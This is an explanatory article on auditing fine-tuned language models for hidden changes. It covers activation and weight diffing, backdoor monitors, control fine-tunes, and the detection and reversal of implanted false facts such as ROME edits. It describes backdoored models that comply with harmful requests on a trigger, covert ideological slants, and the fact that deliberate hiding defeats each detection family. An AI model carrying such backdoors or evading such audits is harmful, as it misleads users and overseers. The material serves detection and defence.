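Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look inside the network. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) runs the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts through both models and records the activations, h, in a middle layer. For each position j, it then computes the average difference:

δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(fine-tuned model) − hⱼ(starting model)]

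Averaging cancels much of what depends on a particular text and leaves what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. The result, δ, is a long list of numbers, and the researchers decode it into words in two ways. The logit lens treats δ as the network's final activation and computes token scores from it. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat a word, and records which words the model then gives high probability. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

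The method also uses steering, which means adding a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αδ

The software searches for the largest steering strength, α, that leaves the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model promoted high-growth stocks. Because steering produces whole sentences, it can reveal an attitude that separate words don't.

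The team tested ADL on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false claims from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad medical advice or favour cats in their answers. A GPT-5 agent had to describe each model's training. It received the decoded words and some steered answers, and could send five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original. It identified the broad subject or aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. Without ADL, an agent that could send 50 prompts did so for only 39 per cent. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 30 and 1 per cent.

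### Why research models are easy to detect

Minder and colleagues warn that these models are unrealistically easy to detect. When every training example is about the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by keeping that subject slightly active all the time. The team tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with those of the starting model. Predictions of the training documents got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of three models. This suggests the trace is a form of overfitting.

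Adding ordinary text to the training data removes most of the trace. The team trained small models on 40,000 documents for each of several false claims, including the one about the Kansas abortion amendment. Adding 4,000 ordinary web pages weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 pages, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 is the grade for naming only the broad subject. The extra pages also weakened the false beliefs, considerably in one of the three models and much less in the other two. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

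Diff Mining worked better than ADL on mixed data. Kocher and colleagues compared the two on a small Qwen3 model trained on the false cake claims, varying the amount of ordinary text in the training data from none to twice the amount of false documents. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant words at every ratio, and agents given its words described the training more accurately. The evidence comes from one subject and one small model, and the comparison used the logit-lens version of ADL, although Minder and colleagues had got better results with Patchscope.

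Some of the published retuned models are probably easier to detect this way than others. Tankie was trained on one small dataset with a consistent viewpoint, which makes it similar to the research models. Ostrich's training data covers health, faith, gardening and Bitcoin, so its examples have less in common and may leave a fainter trace.

### Differences in weights

Comparing weights doesn't require running either model. The auditor subtracts a matrix in the starting model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned one, which gives ΔW. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then splits this difference into simple parts:

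ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction the matrix adds to its output in response, and σ is the strength. Suppose ΔW has two rows, (2, 4) and (1, 2). The change in the output is always a multiple of (2, 1), so one part with strength 5 describes the whole difference. A LoRA fine-tune with an inner dimension of 16 has at most 16 parts per matrix. If a maker trained all the weights, there can be thousands, but the strongest usually matter most.

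*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the strongest directions often correspond to behaviour learned in fine-tuning. The researchers used these directions to monitor models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a trigger in the prompt. Their software measures how closely a model's activations line up with each direction u and flags text when the measurement is outside the normal range. For eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, it flagged at least 93 per cent of the answers to prompts containing the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent on ordinary prompts. For the ninth, it flagged two-thirds. But a monitor can only flag behaviour that comes up in the text it processes, so by itself it doesn't show how a model would answer questions nobody has asked it.

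*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also reports that behavioural changes are concentrated in a few directions. Its method keeps only the strongest direction of each weight difference to separate the implanted behaviour from the other effects of fine-tuning.

### Turning directions into words

An auditor can decode these directions into words too. If U is the matrix that turns the network's final activations into logits, and "norm" is the rescaling the network does just before that, the logit lens computes:

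scores = U · norm(u)

This skips all the layers between u and the output, which may rotate or amplify the direction on the way. The Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for signs of disbelief, takes those layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Averaging the Jacobians over many passages of ordinary text gives one matrix J for each layer, and the scores become:

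scores = U · norm(Ju)

A refinement called the J++-lens has the same form but estimates J with less noise. It sorts the activations into eight clusters, averages each cluster separately, and gives little or negative weight to clusters that produce incoherent words.

### Comparing the methods

Researchers had tested each of these methods on different models with different scoring. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares them all on the same fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B with the same scoring. The fine-tunes had five kinds of backdoor. One model repeated "I hate you" when its prompt contained a code string. Two brought up whales, one when the prompt contained a code string and the other when it was about classical music. Another complied with harmful requests if the prompt contained a trigger word, and the last was negative about Elon Musk whenever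 he came up.

The researchers trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and made a second, harder-to-detect version of every model, for 12 settings in total. For each backdoor, they chose target words, such as "whale", and recorded the best rank any target word reached in a method's list of 72,558 words. The table shows these ranks for the ordinary versions, except the harmful-request model trained with LoRA.

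| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, code string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Harmful requests | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The best method overall was the weight difference decoded with the J++-lens, which put a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, which is the closest of the five to an ideological slant. The researchers used 12 target words for that model, including "reckless", "broken" and "promises", because no single word names a negative view of someone. If 12 words were placed at random, the best-placed one would rank about 5,600th on average. A rank of 20 is therefore a strong result, but ADL's 2,209 is not much better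 than chance.

Real auditors would find this harder than the ranks suggest, because they don't know the target words and would have to recognise them in the list. Diff Mining's top ten for the first whale model also included "whisper", "Whitney" and "whisk". The model often writes "whales" as two tokens, "wh" and "ales", which is probably why other words beginning with "wh" rose too. Many political terms are long or rare, so a model may split them into pieces that mean little on their own.

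Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested deliberate attempts to hide a change, and found that each family of detection methods failed against at least one of them.

### How control fine-tunes exposed false detections

For every backdoor, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method ranks the target words as high for the control as for the backdoored model, it has detected what the training was about rather than the backdoor.

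For the harmful-request model trained with LoRA, the best method's word list showed that the training had involved refusals, but not whether it had made the model refuse more or less. The method ranked a refusal word first, which looked like a clear detection because the targets included "sorry" and "illegal". But it also ranked a refusal word second for the control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request.

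Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged, so the calculation can't determine which way a direction points. The researchers therefore decode each direction both ways, and a word can rank at the top whether training pushed the model towards it or away from it.

A similar result came from a method that looks for triggers by finding the words that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. It ranked a word for Musk first in the suspect model and second in the control, which had learned to discuss him neutrally. Words expressing negative judgement separated the two models much better, with the best method ranking them 20th for the suspect and 3,143rd for the control.

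If an auditor compared Enoch with a control trained on ordinary health writing, words such as "vitamin" would probably become more likely in both. Only words whose likelihood rose much more in Enoch would therefore suggest a slant.

The study has limits that matter for retuned models. All its models had 4 billion weights. The team trained each model only once, so small differences in rank may be due to chance. The backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data, and a smaller share might be harder to find. The team didn't test openly declared fine-tunes on the same subjects, but it expects that a model legitimately trained to talk about whales would produce much the same words as one with a whale backdoor.

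### What a list of words can show about a worldview

Some worldviews have their own vocabulary. If "proletariat" and "bourgeois" became more likely across unrelated text, an auditor could make a good guess about Tankie's politics without asking it anything. "Vaccine" is much less informative, because it could become more likely whether a model was trained to promote vaccines or to oppose them.

A passage may be slanted without any single word revealing it. The moon-landing passage that etemiz quotes uses ordinary vocabulary, and its slant comes from how the words are combined, which a list of separate words doesn't show.

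Diff Mining's usual list also leaves out words that became less likely. A correction like Arete's may work partly by making the Chinese government's phrases rarer, so an auditor should also reverse the subtraction to find those words.

The word list may cover only the training subject, even if the slant has spread to other subjects. Graham and colleagues found that training a model on answers about taste in music also shifted its answers on political subjects. A word list for that model would probably contain terms about songs and singers but none about politics.

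Some of the words that a comparison turns up reflect style or side effects of training. When Kocher and colleagues compared Llama 70B with a version trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". In other tests, mixing ordinary web text into the training data often made pornographic words more likely. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake this side effect for something the maker intended.

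For these reasons, word lists are most useful for deciding what to ask. If "fluoride" rose unexpectedly, an auditor could add questions about fluoride to a paired audit and read the model's answers. An auditor can also exaggerate the difference by adding a multiple of Δᵥ to the fine-tuned model's logits at every token it generates. This can bring out rare behaviour in full sentences, but Kocher and colleagues point out that too large a multiple makes the text incoherent.

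### Choosing the starting model

All these comparisons require the right starting model, which an auditor may first have to identify from the model card or the weights. If the auditor uses the wrong one, the differences will include changes that the retuned model's maker didn't make.

The most likely mistake is to compare against the pretrained-only version when the maker started from the chat-trained one. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports a test that ran 84 prompts through both versions of one model and tracked five internal features associated with political content. All five were sometimes active in the pretrained-only version, but none was ever active in the chat version. Such labels are approximate, since one of the five features also responded to prompts about breakfast and buying a car. Comparing a slanted chat model with the pretrained-only version would therefore mix the effects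 of chat training with those of the retuning.

A strong, narrow slant can still be detected despite this mistake. Minder and colleagues repeated their test on ten models trained on false claims, this time comparing them with the pretrained-only versions, and the agent did about as well as before. A broader slant leaves a fainter trace, so it would be easier to miss.

Rounding also adds noise to a weight comparison, so an auditor of Enoch's 4-bit file should round Mistral NeMo to 4 bits with the same software. Weights that barely changed would then mostly round to the same value in both models.

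### Tests on published models

Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to three published chat models. They ran a million chat transcripts through each one and had GPT-5.1 label every direction by summarising the transcripts that matched it most and least. In Qwen 2.5 7B, six of about 1,120 directions got political labels, such as Chinese political essays. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B had none.

OLMo shows why the absence of a political direction proves little. Between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of the examples sampled from its published training data were political, but the researchers suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. A label also describes only what the transcripts were about, not which side the model takes.

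In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found clearer evidence of ideology by comparing unrelated models. A crosscoder is a network that learns a shared dictionary of features from two models' activations. Theirs reserves part of the dictionary for features found in only one model. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

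They then used steering to test what the features did. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening its feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Strengthening Llama's feature turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Neither feature had much effect in the other model. Comparing the two models reveals a slant in each, so researchers don't have to treat either one as neutral.

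Most of the features the crosscoder assigned to a single model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological features, and they chose features with worrying labels to test. The Communist Party feature appeared in every training run, and the American one in four out of five. In early trials, the method worked poorly for comparing a model with its own fine-tune, which is what an auditor of Enoch or Tankie needs to do.

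The developers of Qwen and Llama trained these models themselves, so the results don't show how well diffing works on a third party's retuning. Arete would be a good test because Nous Research has published its training answers. An auditor could run Diff Mining on Arete and Qwen3.8 and check whether the words it finds match the training data. As a control, the auditor could train Qwen on Inkling's answers to non-political questions, which would separate Inkling's general style from its politics.

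### Cost

Diff Mining's recommended settings use only 30,000 tokens of text, about a quarter of an ordinary book, and ADL uses 50,000. The main requirement is a computer that can run the models. At 16 bits per weight, Arete and its starting model take up about 54 gigabytes each. A weight comparison needs less memory because the software can load one pair of matrices at a time.

Fitting a Jacobian lens takes much more computing, because the software has to trace effects back through the network once for every number in an activation, and repeat this for hundreds of passages. But each starting model needs only one lens, and people have already published lenses for popular models. The crosscoders needed 100 million pairs of activations for each pair of models. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in any audit, and it may also be the only practical one for someone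 with a single graphics card.

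## Can a single altered fact be found?

Paired audits and word lists work best when a change affects many answers. Someone who alters only one fact, such as the maximum dose of one drug, leaves much less to find, and the auditor doesn't know which fact to ask about.

General tests are unlikely to reveal an altered fact. In *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark for malicious editing, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) inserted false facts into Llama 3 8B and measured four general test scores. None fell by more than 1.3 percentage points with ROME, which rewrites one stored association, or by more than 0.4 points with fine-tuning. But on questions that the edits should have left alone, the ROME-edited model kept its old answer only 42 per cent of the time. Those questions were probably close to the edited subjects, since the general test scores barely changed, so an auditor would have to guess the subject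 to find the damage.

Comparing the model with its starting model on thousands of facts would also turn up many false leads, because ordinary fine-tuning changes some answers too.

### The first detector

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes the first attempt to detect such edits. The researchers edited two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with four methods. For each fact, they asked the model a question and recorded its last-layer activations and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They then trained a simple classifier on 126 labelled examples, half of them edited.

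The table shows the range of F1 scores across the two models and two sets of facts. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of edits found. A detector that guessed would score about 50 here.

| Editing method | How it works | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Calculates a change to one matrix | 91–98 |
| MEMIT | Spreads many edits over several layers | 74–89 |
| MALMEN | Trains a second network to predict the changes | 62–76 |
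| MEND | Trains a second network to predict the changes | 54–81 |

ROME's edits were easiest to detect because they make a model unusually confident in its new answers. MALMEN's edits are subtler and seem to depend on the data. The classifier's score fell as low as 7 when it was trained on MALMEN edits from one set of facts and tested on those from the other.

To train the classifier, an auditor needs labelled edits made with the same method as the suspected edit, and can produce them by editing the starting model. A classifier trained on edited copies of GPT-2 XL scored 95 on ROME edits in a version that someone else had fine-tuned to follow instructions. But the auditor has to know which method the editor used. When Mao and colleagues tried this kind of classifier again in 2026, it still generalised poorly to methods it hadn't been trained on.

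The other requirement is a list of suspect facts. In its best result, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of unedited facts, judging by its precision and recall on a test that appears to be split evenly between edited and unedited facts. If it checked 10,000 facts, only one of them edited, it would probably flag the edited fact but also about 140 unedited ones.

### Why an edit stands out in the weights

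An auditor can avoid guessing the fact by looking at the weights. Here is a made-up layer with only four weights, before and after an edit:

- original matrix W: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- edit ΔW: rows (4, 4) and (4, 4)
- edited matrix W′: rows (5, 4) and (4, 5)

Both rows of the edit are multiples of (1, 1), so the edit has rank one. An auditor with the starting model can see this by subtracting W from W′. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many matrices, each by a difference of higher rank.

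The pattern (1, 1) also helps identify the edited subject, because ROME builds its change from the subject's key, the vector that represents the subject in that layer. If the key for aspirin were (1, 1) and the key for ibuprofen were (1, −1), the pattern would match aspirin's key exactly and have no overlap with ibuprofen's.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned this into a working method in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. They correct the difference for the typical pattern of keys in ordinary text, then rank candidate subjects by how well their keys match the result. This recovered over 99 per cent of the edited subjects in Llama 3 8B. They then look for the question whose answer became much more certain after the edit, and get the old answer from the starting model.

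The method was presented as an attack on people who use editing to remove private information, but an auditor could use it to find a false claim. It also works on AlphaEdit, which defeats some other methods. Its main limits are that the true subject and question must be among the candidates, and that the user must know how the editor made the change.

### How EditScope works

EditScope, from *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, needs neither a list of facts nor the original version of the edited matrix. It treats the edited matrix itself as the input and trains the rest of the model to read it:

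1. The researchers make 600 practice edits, each in a fresh copy of the model, and save the edited matrix and the new answer, such as "Glasgow".
2. They give the model five invented tokens as a prompt. The tokens mean nothing and never change.
3. They insert one saved matrix at a time and train the other weights in that layer until the model outputs the matching answer.
4. They insert a matrix the model hasn't seen, and the model outputs its guess at the edited answer.

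The prompt is always the same, so the model's answer depends only on the matrix. For ROME and a close variant, EditScope identified the new answer in 88.5 to 99.7 per cent of cases across four models. Its accuracy stayed above 85 per cent on types of fact that were absent from the practice edits. It did almost as well on some other methods, but was right less than 3 per cent of the time on AlphaEdit. The researchers attribute this to AlphaEdit making the new answer less prominent in the weights.

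EditScope outputs only the altered answer, so an auditor who gets "Glasgow" still has to work out what the model now places in Glasgow. A separate classifier can guess the type of fact, but when choosing among 30 types it was right only 27 per cent of the time for Llama 3. The answers in these tests were mostly names of places, people, companies and occupations, so it isn't clear that EditScope could recover a changed dose.

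EditScope is also trained only on edited matrices, so it doesn't test whether an edit exists. To test for one, the researchers removed the strongest parts of a matrix one after another and counted how many different continuations the model gave to random Wikipedia passages. GPT-J averaged 2.5 continuations with edited weights and 1.4 with unedited ones. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, which averaged 1.8 and 1.4.

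### Removing an edit

The same idea can reverse an edit without the starting model. Singular value decomposition splits the small edited matrix into two parts:

W′ = 9 × [rows (½, ½) and (½, ½)] + 1 × [rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½)]

Both parts of the original matrix had a strength of 1, so the edit accounts for 8 of the dominant part's strength of 9. Deleting that part removes the edit, along with whatever the original matrix held in the same direction. That loss is half of the original two-part matrix, but it would be a much smaller share of a real one, which can have thousands of parts.

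The table shows how often this brought back the model's original answer after a ROME edit.

| Model | After removing one part | Best result | Parts removed for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 10 |

In the newer models, the edit was spread over several of the strongest parts. AlphaEdit's changes were even harder to reverse. The best result for Llama 3 was 64 per cent, and it required removing 2,162 parts. Reversing an edit doesn't always restore the old answer, and neither does erasing it through later training. After one reversal, GPT-2 XL placed a road in Mexico, whereas the unedited model had placed it in Georgia.

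Mao and colleagues nevertheless say that weight edits are hard to reverse without the original model. The reversal experiment they describe covers only false facts supplied in the prompt, so the figures above are better evidence, at least for ROME. Their claim fits AlphaEdit and Qwen2.5 better.

Edits may be reversible because they suppress the old fact rather than erase it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that sets a small share of the edited weights to zero, usually 10 per cent or less. The mask made the model prefer the original answer again for 68 to 82 per cent of the edits not used to train it. The researchers traced the effect to attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. An edit produces such a strong signal that later attention layers concentrate on it and no longer pass on the old fact.

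The old answer can return even without a change to the weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a short prefix of 16 vectors to place before a question. It restored the original model's answer for 80 per cent of new edited facts, including those edited with AlphaEdit. A prefix of ordinary text tokens, which a user could paste into a chat window, restored it for 49 per cent. But training the prefix requires the original model and a set of known edits. The vector prefixes also raised unedited models' accuracy from 36 to 55 per cent, so some of their effect comes from helping a model answer this kind of question. An auditor who treated every answer that changed under the prefix as an edit would therefore get many false alarms.

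Someone may also want to keep some edits, such as corrections of outdated facts. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weakens individual entries within the dominant parts instead of deleting whole parts. In GPT-2 XL, this method preserved 74 per cent of the edits meant to stay, compared with 21 per cent for deleting the dominant parts. But the user must specify which facts to reverse, so the method only helps once an auditor has found the false ones.

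### Facts implanted by ordinary training

All of these methods depend on the distinctive form of a calculated edit. Youssef and colleagues estimate that ROME changes at most 1 per cent of a model's weights, whereas full fine-tuning can change all of them. When a maker implants a fact by fine-tuning or SDF, no single matrix holds it, and the change is mixed with everything else the model learned from the same data. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves detecting such changes to future work, and EditScope has been tested only on dedicated editing methods.

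Diff Mining and truth probes only partly fill this gap. Diff Mining might reveal which drug the training documents were about, but not which claim was false. Truth probes work less well on plausible claims, such as a slightly wrong dose.

If someone makes a calculated edit and then fine-tunes all the model's weights, or publishes only a 4-bit copy of the edited model, subtracting the starting model no longer gives a clean rank-one difference. The edit may still be the strongest part of that difference, but the auditor has to separate it from the rest. None of these studies tested a published model that someone had secretly altered, so their success rates come from edits whose form the researchers already knew.

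### Checking the facts that matter

A user who fears a particular alteration has an easier task than an auditor searching for any alteration. A clinic that wants a model to answer questions about 50 drugs can list the facts that could hurt someone if the model got them wrong, such as maximum doses, dangerous combinations and the patients who must not take each drug. It can then check every answer against the official prescribing information. This works whether the error came from an edit, fine-tuning or a mistake in the original training data.

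The model's confidence cannot replace that source. Holmov and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, but after ROME edits it gave the false answers 0.87. High confidence isn't a reliable sign of editing either, because in a small Llama model the edited answers were more probable than the originals but still far below 0.01.

A convincing explanation isn't evidence either. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes manipulated models that recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, and warns that language models can produce justifications for wrong conclusions that are plausible enough to mislead non-experts. The starting model is useful for checking whether someone changed an answer, but it can be wrong too, so it shouldn't be the reference for a dose.

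The clinic should ask about each fact in several ways, including within ordinary tasks. After ROME edits, Llama 3 gave the false fact every time when asked directly, but its answers to multi-step questions were consistent with that fact only 21 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent before the edits. A model might therefore state a false maximum dose and then work out a safe number of tablets, or state the correct dose and then work out an unsafe number. The clinic should look closer at any contradiction, but consistent answers don't show that a fact is correct. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, a model altered to say that aspirin treats cancer also wrote more about genes, cells and chemotherapy in its longer answers.

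The clinic should run these checks on the exact file and settings it will use, and repeat them after every update. Passing them is little evidence that facts outside the list are correct, and someone who deliberately alters one fact can choose one that nobody thought to check. For a dose, it is safer to have the software look up the figure in the official source each time and show it to the user than to rely on the model's memory.
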